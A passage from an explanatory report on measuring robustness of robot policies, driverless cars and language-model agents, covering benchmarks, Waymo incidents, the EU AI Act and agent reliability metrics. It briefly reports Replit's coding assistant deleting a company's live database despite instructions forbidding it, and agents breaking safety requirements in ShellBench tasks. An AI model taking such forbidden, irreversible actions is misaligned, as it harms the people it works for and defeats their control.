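| Policy implementation | The network's outputs are rounded | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Dynamics | The obstacles start to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | Rewards and penalties have new sizes | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN has the highest score when the obstacles start to move and the lowest when the agent's starting position changes. Many of the smaller differences are uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. The immediate effect of a shift is also hard to see because the success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so the first episode after the change can lower it by at most two percentage points.

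Wibowo and colleagues conclude that robustness to one source does not justify a claim about the others. The reversals in these results refute a general rule that robustness to one source implies robustness to another, but they don't show how often the two occur together.

### Robot arms on an altered tabletop

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Several policies now succeed in more than 95% of episodes, but the test conditions closely resemble those in training. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) presents a harder benchmark based on the same tasks. Its developers had seen policies reach for an object that was no longer there, and make almost the same movements when given meaningless tokens instead of an instruction.

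The benchmark has 42 kinds of change, all of which keep the original goal and test of success. Twenty-two are made before the episode starts, such as moving the camera or adding an object that resembles the target. The other 20 occur during the episode. For example, the target may move as the gripper approaches, or a camera may stop sending images.

The developers tested 17 policies on eight tasks. Twelve are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Three are world-action models, which build on predictions of how the scene will develop, and two come from work aimed at robustness. The table shows the success rates of six of the 17.

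| Policy | Original conditions | Changes before the episode | Changes during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| $\pi_0$ | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

Across all 17 policies, success fell by an average of 32.1 percentage points under the changes made before the episode and 26.5 points under those made during it. The original score poorly predicts how the strong policies rank under these changes. FastWAM originally scores 4.5 points higher than $\pi_{0.5}$, but it scores 10.8 points lower when the changes are made before the episode.

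A policy can also have a high average and still fail almost completely under one change. When the change is a fixed delay or a different frequency of acting or replanning, 15 of the 17 policies succeed at most 5% of the time, while X-VLA reaches 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%. MolmoAct2 has the best average for changes made in advance but never succeeds under this one. Ranking policies by their worst result would put it level with several much weaker ones.

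Similar changes can have different effects depending on when they occur. LingBot-VA succeeds 56.7% of the time when the plate or basket starts in a new position, and 29.2% when it moves during the episode. With camera changes, it does worse when the change is made in advance and lasts (6.3%) than when the change is made during the episode and may be temporary (60.8%).

Rewording the instruction lowers the scores of 15 of the 17 policies by less than five points. This does not show that the policies understand what they have to do, because a policy that ignored its instructions would pass this test too. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), an earlier benchmark paper, reports that models tend to ignore the instruction completely. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), distracting instructions reduced the success rates of two of the seven policies to nearly zero.

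### Combined changes and further training

A policy that copes with two changes separately may fail when they occur together. Cosmos Policy succeeds 87.5% of the time with a changed opening for the object and 99.2% with changed colours. If combining the changes caused no new failures, at least 86.7% of episodes with both would succeed, but only 12.9% do.

The tests of combined changes may not be comparable with the tests of single changes, however. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds about 20% of the time when something blocks the plate or basket, but 73.8% of the time when the same kind of blockage comes with a sudden displacement of the robot's joints. Adding a second problem should not make a task so much easier, so the settings probably differ.

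Training on the listed changes helps with some of them. The developers trained $\pi_{0.5}$ further on 800 demonstrations with changes and 800 without, then tested it on altered versions of eight tasks that this training had included only in their original form. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the robot's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a changed camera position. Because the tests used the same kinds of change as the training, they show that the policy can handle a familiar change in a task it had practised only without changes, but not that it can handle entirely new tasks or new kinds of change.

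### How large a change to test

The average drop in success depends on how large a change the benchmark's developers choose. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies the robot's hardware setup at five levels of severity. Average success falls from 93.2% under the original conditions to 91.4% at the first level, 76.7% at the third and 50.9% at the fifth. A benchmark limited to the first level would make the same policies look robust.

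Scores also depend on the mix of changes tested. LIBERO-Plus reports drops from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the camera position and the robot's starting state. A newer policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. The 80.03% is an average over all kinds of change, including easier ones, so comparing it with the earlier result doesn't show how much policies have improved on the hardest changes.

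Human reviewers checked six times whether each of the 1,648 altered tasks in LIBERO-Pro2.0 was valid and physically possible. Their review does not show how often a robot in a kitchen or warehouse would face these conditions. The benchmark also keeps mass, friction and stiffness fixed, and a dropped object appears in a new place instead of falling. A policy could therefore do well on every test and still drop a cup that is heavier than the one it trained with.

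## Driverless cars and the written list of operating conditions

Unlike a robot arm in a benchmark, which faces only the changes its developers thought of, a driverless taxi faces whatever happens in the street. Regulators want to know in advance which streets and what weather it can handle, so engineers write an operational design domain (ODD), the list of conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to operate.

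The term comes from J3016, a standard in which the engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 4 car drives without human help, but only inside its domain, and it must stop safely when it can't continue. The domain can restrict the place, the time of day or the weather, or require a road feature, such as a barrier between opposing traffic.

### What goes on the list

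ISO 34503, a 2023 international standard, groups the operating conditions under three headings. Scenery includes road types, junctions and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light, dust and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the car's own speed.

In California a company can't deploy driverless cars without such a list. A manufacturer must identify the domain in its application to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether the cars may use public roads, according to the state's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2026). The table shows three approved domains, one from Waymo (2018), the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, and two from the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle testing permit holders*.

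| Company | Places | Time | Speed | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2018 | Parts of Mountain View and four neighbouring towns | Day and night | Roads with limits up to 65 mph | Includes fog and light rain |
| WeRide | San Jose and Santa Clara | Day | 50 mph | Clear or cloudy, light rain |
| Zoox | Foster City and part of San Francisco | Day and night | 40 or 45 mph, depending on the city | Clear, light rain and fog |

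If these lists are closed, they exclude any condition they don't mention, so WeRide's cars are not allowed to drive at night and Zoox's are not allowed to drive in heavy rain. Even a closed list needs numbers before anyone can test it. For example, a common meteorological scale defines "light" rain as less than about 2.5 millimetres an hour.

Waymo has since moved to an open domain. Waymo (2026) describes it as all roadway types and areas that a taxi or delivery service can reach, including freeways, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits. These entries have not changed since the DMV approved them in March 2025. An open list is more useful to passengers but gives testers much less guidance on what to test.

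A driverless car's operating domain supplies only one of the four parts of a robustness specification, the conditions covered. It doesn't define a failure or set an acceptable failure rate. It also protects people only if someone can tell when the car is about to leave the domain. A map and a clock are enough to check limits on streets and hours, but to detect heavy rain the car needs a sensor or a weather service.

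### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

A car can be dangerous inside its domain even when nothing in it is broken. Its camera system may mistake the side of a white lorry for bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", while a separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts. ISO 21448 divides the scenarios a car may meet into four areas.

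| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers have examined the scenario, and the car copes | Engineers know that the car fails |
| Unknown | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | The car would fail, and nobody knows it yet |

Engineers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by improving the car or by excluding the scenario from the domain. Before they can do either for an unknown scenario, they have to find it. They search by analysing what could confuse each sensor, running randomly varied simulations, driving long distances with a safety driver and monitoring the cars in service. The standard's aim is to make the remaining risk from both known and unknown unsafe scenarios acceptably low, since nobody can show that every unsafe scenario has been found.

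The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough probability that the next unusual event will be of a kind not yet recorded. If a fleet has recorded 20,000 unusual events, and 60 kinds of event have occurred exactly once, that probability is about 60/20,000, or 0.3%. The estimate applies only if the next event comes from the same streets and seasons as the earlier ones, and it does not measure how many of the new kinds are dangerous.

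### Combinations of conditions

A car that copes with rain and with roadworks may still fail when it meets roadworks in the rain. Suppose a domain has ten attributes, such as rain, light and road type, and each has five values. The number of combinations is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

If each combination took one minute to simulate, a single computer would need more than 18 years to simulate them all. A thousand computers could do it in a week, but twenty attributes would give about 95 trillion combinations. Each combination also covers countless situations, because the other road users can be anywhere.

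Testers therefore often settle for covering every pair of values. Two attributes with five values each have 25 pairs, and a single test can include only one of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. The number stays small because each test of ten attributes covers 45 pairs at once, one for every two attributes. For up to six attributes, 25 tests are enough. Ten attributes need somewhat more, but a few dozen are enough.

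This method finds any failure that two values always cause together. It can easily miss a failure that needs three values, such as low sun, a wet road and a parked lorry. Any three attributes have 125 combinations of values, so 40 tests include at most 32% of them. The method also cannot find a failure that depends on an attribute not on the list.

### Driving for millions of miles without a death

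Instead of choosing scenarios, a company can let its cars drive and count the failures. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that still leaves this chance at 5% is the 95% upper bound, and for large $n$

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A car that passes 1,000 stopped school buses correctly could still fail at three in every thousand.

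On American roads about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that, a company would need

$$\frac{3}{1.2/100{,}000{,}000} = 250 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. One death raises the 3 to about 4.7 and the distance to about 395 million miles. In *NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)*, the US road safety regulator put Waymo's total at more than 100 million miles by July 2025, with about two million more each week. A hundred million miles without a death would leave the upper bound at 3 per 100 million, two and a half times the rate on American roads.

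The calculation also treats all those miles as trials of the same car on the same kind of road. New software can invalidate that assumption overnight. If a version stays in service for eight weeks, a fleet of that size drives about 16 million miles with it, and even a perfect record leaves the bound at about 19 deaths per 100 million miles. Developers can argue that most of the system stays the same from one version to the next, but the argument then rests on engineering as well as on the count. (Tests of language models run into the same arithmetic when failures are rare.)

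Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is stronger. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, gives the company's figure of 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Both are Waymo's own comparisons. The Los Angeles Times' analysis in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Both can be true because the rate falls when mileage grows faster than crashes.

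A low crash rate is also compatible with serious failures that cause no crash, and two of Waymo's best-known failures were of this kind.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went out. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted the company's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

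According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars' rule for a dark traffic signal is to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

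Public hearings later revealed that cars had stood still for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times and that people had to remove about 60 of them by hand, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

To use invented numbers, suppose the remote staff can answer 100 questions a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage brings 150 a minute, the queue grows by 50 cars every minute, and after half an hour a car that asks a question waits 15 minutes for the answer. In a test with one car at one dark junction, the staff would have answered within seconds.

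Dark traffic signals were within the written domain. The list includes city streets, its entries for roads and speeds make no exception for dark signals, and Waymo had designed its cars to cross junctions where the signals were out. The fault was in the cars' behaviour, particularly the way they asked people for confirmation. Waymo says it set up these confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. In ISO 21448's terms, a single dark junction was a known and apparently safe scenario, but hundreds of them with a large fleet on the road turned out to be an unknown unsafe one.

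The list also left out how many cars in the fleet might need help at the same moment, because an operational design domain usually describes the surroundings of one car. A tester who varied only the listed roads and speeds would never have varied that number. Waymo could have added a condition such as "remote staff answer within 30 seconds", but it would also have needed a plan for the cars already on the road when that condition failed.

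A car abstains by stopping, which does far more harm than rejecting a sentence of fan fiction. A car that stops in a junction blocks other people, and the disruption grows with the number of cars that stop. Waymo planned to give its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal regulator, wants rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe, and the engineer Philip Koopman wants companies to prove that they can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the mobile network as well as the power, in which case more remote staff wouldn't help.

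### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The agency concluded that there had probably been other such incidents, given the number of miles Waymo's cars were driving.

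In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software feature meant to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

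Engineers identified the problem in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of twelve citations and no collisions.

These encounters happened in conditions that are ordinary for a taxi. California's list does not apply in Texas or Georgia, but its entries for roads and speeds would not have excluded them either. School buses are common and the law on them is clear, so adding "school buses" to the list would have changed nothing. The fault was in the car's behaviour, because two functions that each made sense combined to produce a violation. A test of every pair of road conditions could have missed it if the tests had used the earlier software release. Repeating a fixed set of school-bus scenarios after each software change would have been more likely to catch it.

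The list did offer a temporary remedy, since Waymo could restrict its cars' operating hours without improving their software. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025) noted this in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* and asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply.

The violations continued after the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The morning was clear and dry, and the road had a 35 mph limit. The car stopped for the bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended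 stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

This incident might have counted as a success in a test of the software alone, since the car stopped and sent its remote staff a sensible question. The failure criterion has to apply to the car and its remote staff together, because the safety of the children at the bus depends on both.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, and said most of the incidents had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but applying the rule of three requires the number of stopped buses the cars met in that time, which Waymo didn't give. Citations also undercount violations, because someone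 has to record each one. Waymo's own recall report lists an event on 22 September that the company found through its monitoring but that led to no citation.

### When a regulator shortens the list

Waymo's list includes freeways, but in 2026 its cars mishandled freeway construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in April, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software.

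In November three more cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Excluding only construction zones would have restricted Waymo much less. But a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone can't tell that it is about to enter one, so a written exclusion would not keep it out. Maps help only with planned closures. The DMV instead set a boundary that the cars can reliably detect, which excluded many harmless miles along with the dangerous ones. Flooded roads raised a similar difficulty in May, when Waymo recalled its cars because they might drive into the water (NHTSA,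 *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). A limit on water depth in the operating domain is useful only if the car can judge the depth and acts on that judgement.

### Robustness without a list in the EU's AI Act

European law takes a different approach to many other uses of AI. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require these systems to reach and maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They will have to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems. A separate paragraph of the article covers attacks, including adversarial examples.

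The article contains no list of environments, no perturbation set and no maximum failure rate. A legislator could hardly specify these for every use the Act covers, from sorting job applications to running a power grid. The system's provider supplies much of the missing detail. It states the intended purpose, and Article 13 requires its instructions to give the level of robustness it has tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. If the provider is careful, its instructions would come close to an operational design domain. But a provider could also describe the purpose of a program that sorts job applications without mentioning applicants who write in a second language, and then test it only on native speakers. Article 10 makes this harder to defend because it requires the training and test data to suit the setting where people will use the system.

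Driverless cars mostly fall outside these rules. The Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval law and calls for the European Commission to take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require the manufacturer to describe the operational design domain.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail for the systems that Article 15 does cover. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. If the Commission accepts such a standard and publishes a reference to it, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

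## Measuring language-model agents over repeated runs and varied conditions

The AI Act largely leaves measuring the robustness of high-risk systems to their providers. This is especially hard for a language-model agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search the web, edit files or issue a refund. Developers can't list in advance every web page, tool and instruction the agent will encounter. The agent may also complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A language model's output is usually partly random, and even with this randomness switched off, rounding differences that depend on server load can change it.

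### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two scores describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If an agent completes task $t$ with probability $p_t$ and its attempts are independent, the averages over $T$ tasks are

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-p_t)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

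Suppose a steady agent always completes eight of ten tasks and never completes the other two, while an erratic agent completes each task 80% of the time.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Pass^5 | 80% | 32.8% |

A programmer whose tests immediately show whether the code works would prefer the erratic agent, because she can try again. An airline whose agent issues refunds without supervision would prefer the steady one, because once the airline knows which two tasks the agent fails, it can give them to its staff.

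### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a single success rate leaves out too much. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability, and derived four dimensions of it, measured by twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
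|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up under tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results (calibration), separates successes from failures (discrimination), and does both (the Brier score) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

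For outcome consistency, let $\hat p_t$ be the share of runs in which the agent completed task $t$. The score for that task is

$$(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

and the metric is the average of these scores over all tasks.

Four successes in five runs give a score of $(2\times0.8-1)^2 = 0.36$, and three give 0.04. Five successes give 1, but so do five failures, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. With only five runs, the metric also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 because chance often produces lopsided results, such as four successes out of five.

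The score can also fall as an agent improves. Over many runs, an agent that completes each task 10% of the time scores 0.64. If a new model raises that rate to 80%, the score drops to 0.36.

Two of the other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions across runs, one by kind and the other by order. Suppose the agent searches, reads and writes in one run, and reads, searches and writes in the next. Both runs have the same kinds of action, so the first metric is 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the second is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. An auditor who has to follow what the agent did may care about such differences, but a user who wants fresh ideas probably won't.

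The three robustness metrics divide the accuracy under changed conditions by the accuracy $\mathrm{Acc}_0$ under the original ones:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},1\right),\qquad R_{\text{env}} = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{pert}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},1\right),\qquad R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},1\right)$$

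For $R_{\text{fault}}$, tools time out or return errors. For $R_{\text{env}}$, a database might list its fields in another order or write dates differently. For $R_{\text{prompt}}$, the instruction is worded differently but means the same thing.

Because these are ratios, a weak agent can score higher than a strong one. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% under faults scores 0.90, while one that falls from 40% to 38% scores 0.95 despite completing about half as many tasks. The ratios also compare averages, so they can miss changes in individual tasks. If an agent completes tasks 1 to 5 of ten with the original wording and tasks 6 to 10 with the new wording, $R_{\text{prompt}}$ is 1 even though every outcome has changed.

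To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each task how confident it is. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds at 70% of its tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help a user decide which results to check. Its Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, is 0.79. If it instead reported 95% after each success and 30% after each failure, the score would be 0.97, and a user could check only the low-confidence results.

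Severity matters because some mistakes are easy to undo and others are not. Replit's coding assistant, for instance, deleted a company's live database although its instructions forbade it. The safety score combines the share of tasks without a violation, $S_{\text{comp}}$, with $S_{\text{harm}}$, which falls as the violations get worse:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

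The researchers average the other three dimensions into an overall score but leave safety out, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. But the safety score is also an average, so violations of the highest severity in 1% of tasks give the same score, 0.99, as violations of the lowest severity in 4%.

A language model that judges whether a rule was broken makes mistakes too. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) treats a model that returns such yes-or-no verdicts as having two error rates, one for false acceptances and one for false rejections. Both matter when violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, and the judge catches 90% of these violations but wrongly flags 2% of the other tasks. The judge then reports violations in 2.9% of tasks, and more than two thirds of its reports are false.

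### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to mid-2026 releases such as Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench, whose 2024 paper introduced pass^k, simulates customer service tasks such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Earlier work had found errors such as wrong answer keys in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

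Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. In separate runs, the researchers injected tool faults with 20% probability or changed the formats of tools and data.

Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Even the newest models often completed a task in some runs and failed it in others. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

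The formula for outcome consistency may account for part of the lag, since an agent's score falls when it goes from almost always failing a task to often succeeding. The formula may also help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, since a small model that fails a hard task five times out of five still scores 1 on it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more. Inconsistency is still a problem, because two agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as the steady and the erratic one, and the success rate alone doesn't show which is which.

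Tool faults and format changes did little harm to most models. The effect of the 20% fault rate depends on how the faults are distributed. If each call fails independently, an agent that retries a failed call up to twice will succeed 99.2% of the time. In an hour-long outage, all three attempts would fail. Similarly, the dark traffic lights in San Francisco caused so much trouble because many cars needed help at once.

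Agents coped better with technical failures than with paraphrases, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. Models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost to paraphrasing. Some of that loss could come from the paraphrases themselves. If one in twenty left out a detail the task needs, even an agent unaffected by wording would score about 0.95.

Progress on the other two dimensions was uneven. The agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA it got no better at separating successes from failures, and in some recent models it got worse. On τ-bench, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

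Errors in the answer key affect some of these results. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Almost every agent had better scores for predictability and safety on the 26 clean τ-bench tasks than on the full set, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

Twenty-six tasks is also a small sample. If an agent always got the same result on a given task, a success rate of 70% would have a standard error of about nine percentage points, and repeating the same tasks would not reduce it. Rabanser and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks and call their changes "only a subset of the environment shifts agents face in practice".

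### Elementary questions in families of four

A paraphrase rewords a question without changing its answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark released on 24 November 2026, also varies the question itself. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each built around one original question. In one example from the paper, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The models answer in a single turn without tools, so the scores describe the models alone, not complete agents.

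Varying a question can reveal errors that repeating it can't. Suppose a model always counts the mugs correctly in three pictures and always miscounts them in the fourth. Its outcome consistency would be 1 because each picture gives the same outcome on every run, but comparing outcomes across the four pictures would reveal the failure.

The benchmark's main score, family pass^4, measures success across both repeated runs and related questions. Family pass@4 measures what a model can do at its best, and the difference between the two is the family reliability gap. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly in a single attempt and reached 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4, they scored 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

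Part of any such gap arises because a strict score requires several answers to all be correct. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time, four independent answers are all correct 88.5% of the time, and sixteen are all correct 61% of the time. A strict score can therefore be well below the single-attempt score even if no question is especially hard. The gap still matters to someone who needs every answer to be right.

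The scores don't measure how often models get simple questions wrong in ordinary use, because the developers kept an original question only if at least one of five models made at least one error in four attempts. The question also had to be simple and solvable with common sense, and a model's failure on it had to be surprising, a criterion the paper calls "Shock Value". ImageNet-A was selected in a similar way and contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

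The filter also lets in some easy questions by chance. If each of the five models had a 1% chance of getting a question wrong on each attempt, about 18% of such questions would pass the filter because at least one of the 20 attempts went wrong. The models would answer almost all of these questions correctly the next time.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months. The way the questions were chosen may exaggerate that progress. Google chose them using the mistakes of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which puts those models at a disadvantage compared with newer ones. Google is also inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, so the same kind of selection will keep the test hard.

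Performance also differs greatly between kinds of question, which the average doesn't show. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helps far less with it than with text and symbols. An office that sends a model only text should therefore expect fewer failures than one that sends photographs, even if both consult the same leaderboard.

### Three identical runs on everyday errands

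ShellBench, also published in November 2026, tests agents on personal errands in an environment with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, the evaluation used more than ten million anonymised interactions with real agents. To test consistency, the researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions.

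The most advanced agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed in more than a third of attempts, according to UA.News. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three runs.

A score for three runs is more informative next to the success rate in single attempts. Take an invented agent that succeeds in 60% of single attempts and completes 45% of tasks in all three runs. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be

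$$0.6^3 \approx 22\%$$

The agent's 45% is about twice as high, so the tasks can't all be equally hard for it. It may, for example, always complete 40% of the tasks, never complete 20%, and complete each of the remaining 40% half the time.

Many other mixtures would also fit the two figures, within limits. If both figures come from the same three runs, tasks that the agent completed every time account for 45 of the 60 percentage points. The other 15 points come from tasks that it completed once or twice in three runs, which must make up between 22.5% and 45% of all tasks. The agent failed every time on the remaining 10% to 32.5%. If it had the same 60% chance of success on every task, it would have failed all three attempts on only about 6% of them.

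The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as failure. According to UA.News, agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts and in about 10% of those with a broadly correct result. Some of these errors were systematic. In one task, agents failed to account for a child who had to be picked up from school in 79.5% of cases. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time.

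### The same model in another harness

A language model reaches its tools and data through a harness, the software that passes on its requests and returns the results. ShellBench's developers compared models in five harnesses. GPT-6 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but worse in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The model generally made more difference than the harness, but the harness mattered more for stronger models.

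A new harness changes the model's environment, since it can alter the available tools, what they return and the information the model receives. Muse Wonder Full's drop corresponds to an environment robustness ratio of $38.1/56 = 0.68$. Rabanser and colleagues found ratios close to 1 for most models when they changed names and formats within one harness. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the models and tasks differ. Still, they suggest that robustness to small format changes is a poor predictor of robustness to a change of the whole harness.

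Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that other harnesses could produce quite different reliability profiles. Their two harnesses also worked differently, which could partly explain why gains were moderate on τ-bench but close to zero on GAIA.

To find out whether the model or the harness is at fault, developers need separate records of what each did. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* recommends recording each model contribution before any other component acts on it. In its example, GPT-4's initial plans were valid for 40 of 100 planning problems. A harness that checked plans and asked for new ones could raise the share of problems solved without making the model better at planning. Developers need both success rates, but users depend on the complete system, as the children at the school bus depended on both the car and its remote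 staff.

Any claim about an agent, such as "succeeds in 56% of attempts", is also incomplete unless its conditions include the name of the harness, and probably its version. ShellBench did not test the harnesses in consumer products such as Meta's Muse app, so its scores may not match what users of those products experience.

### Whether the metrics specify reliability or sample it

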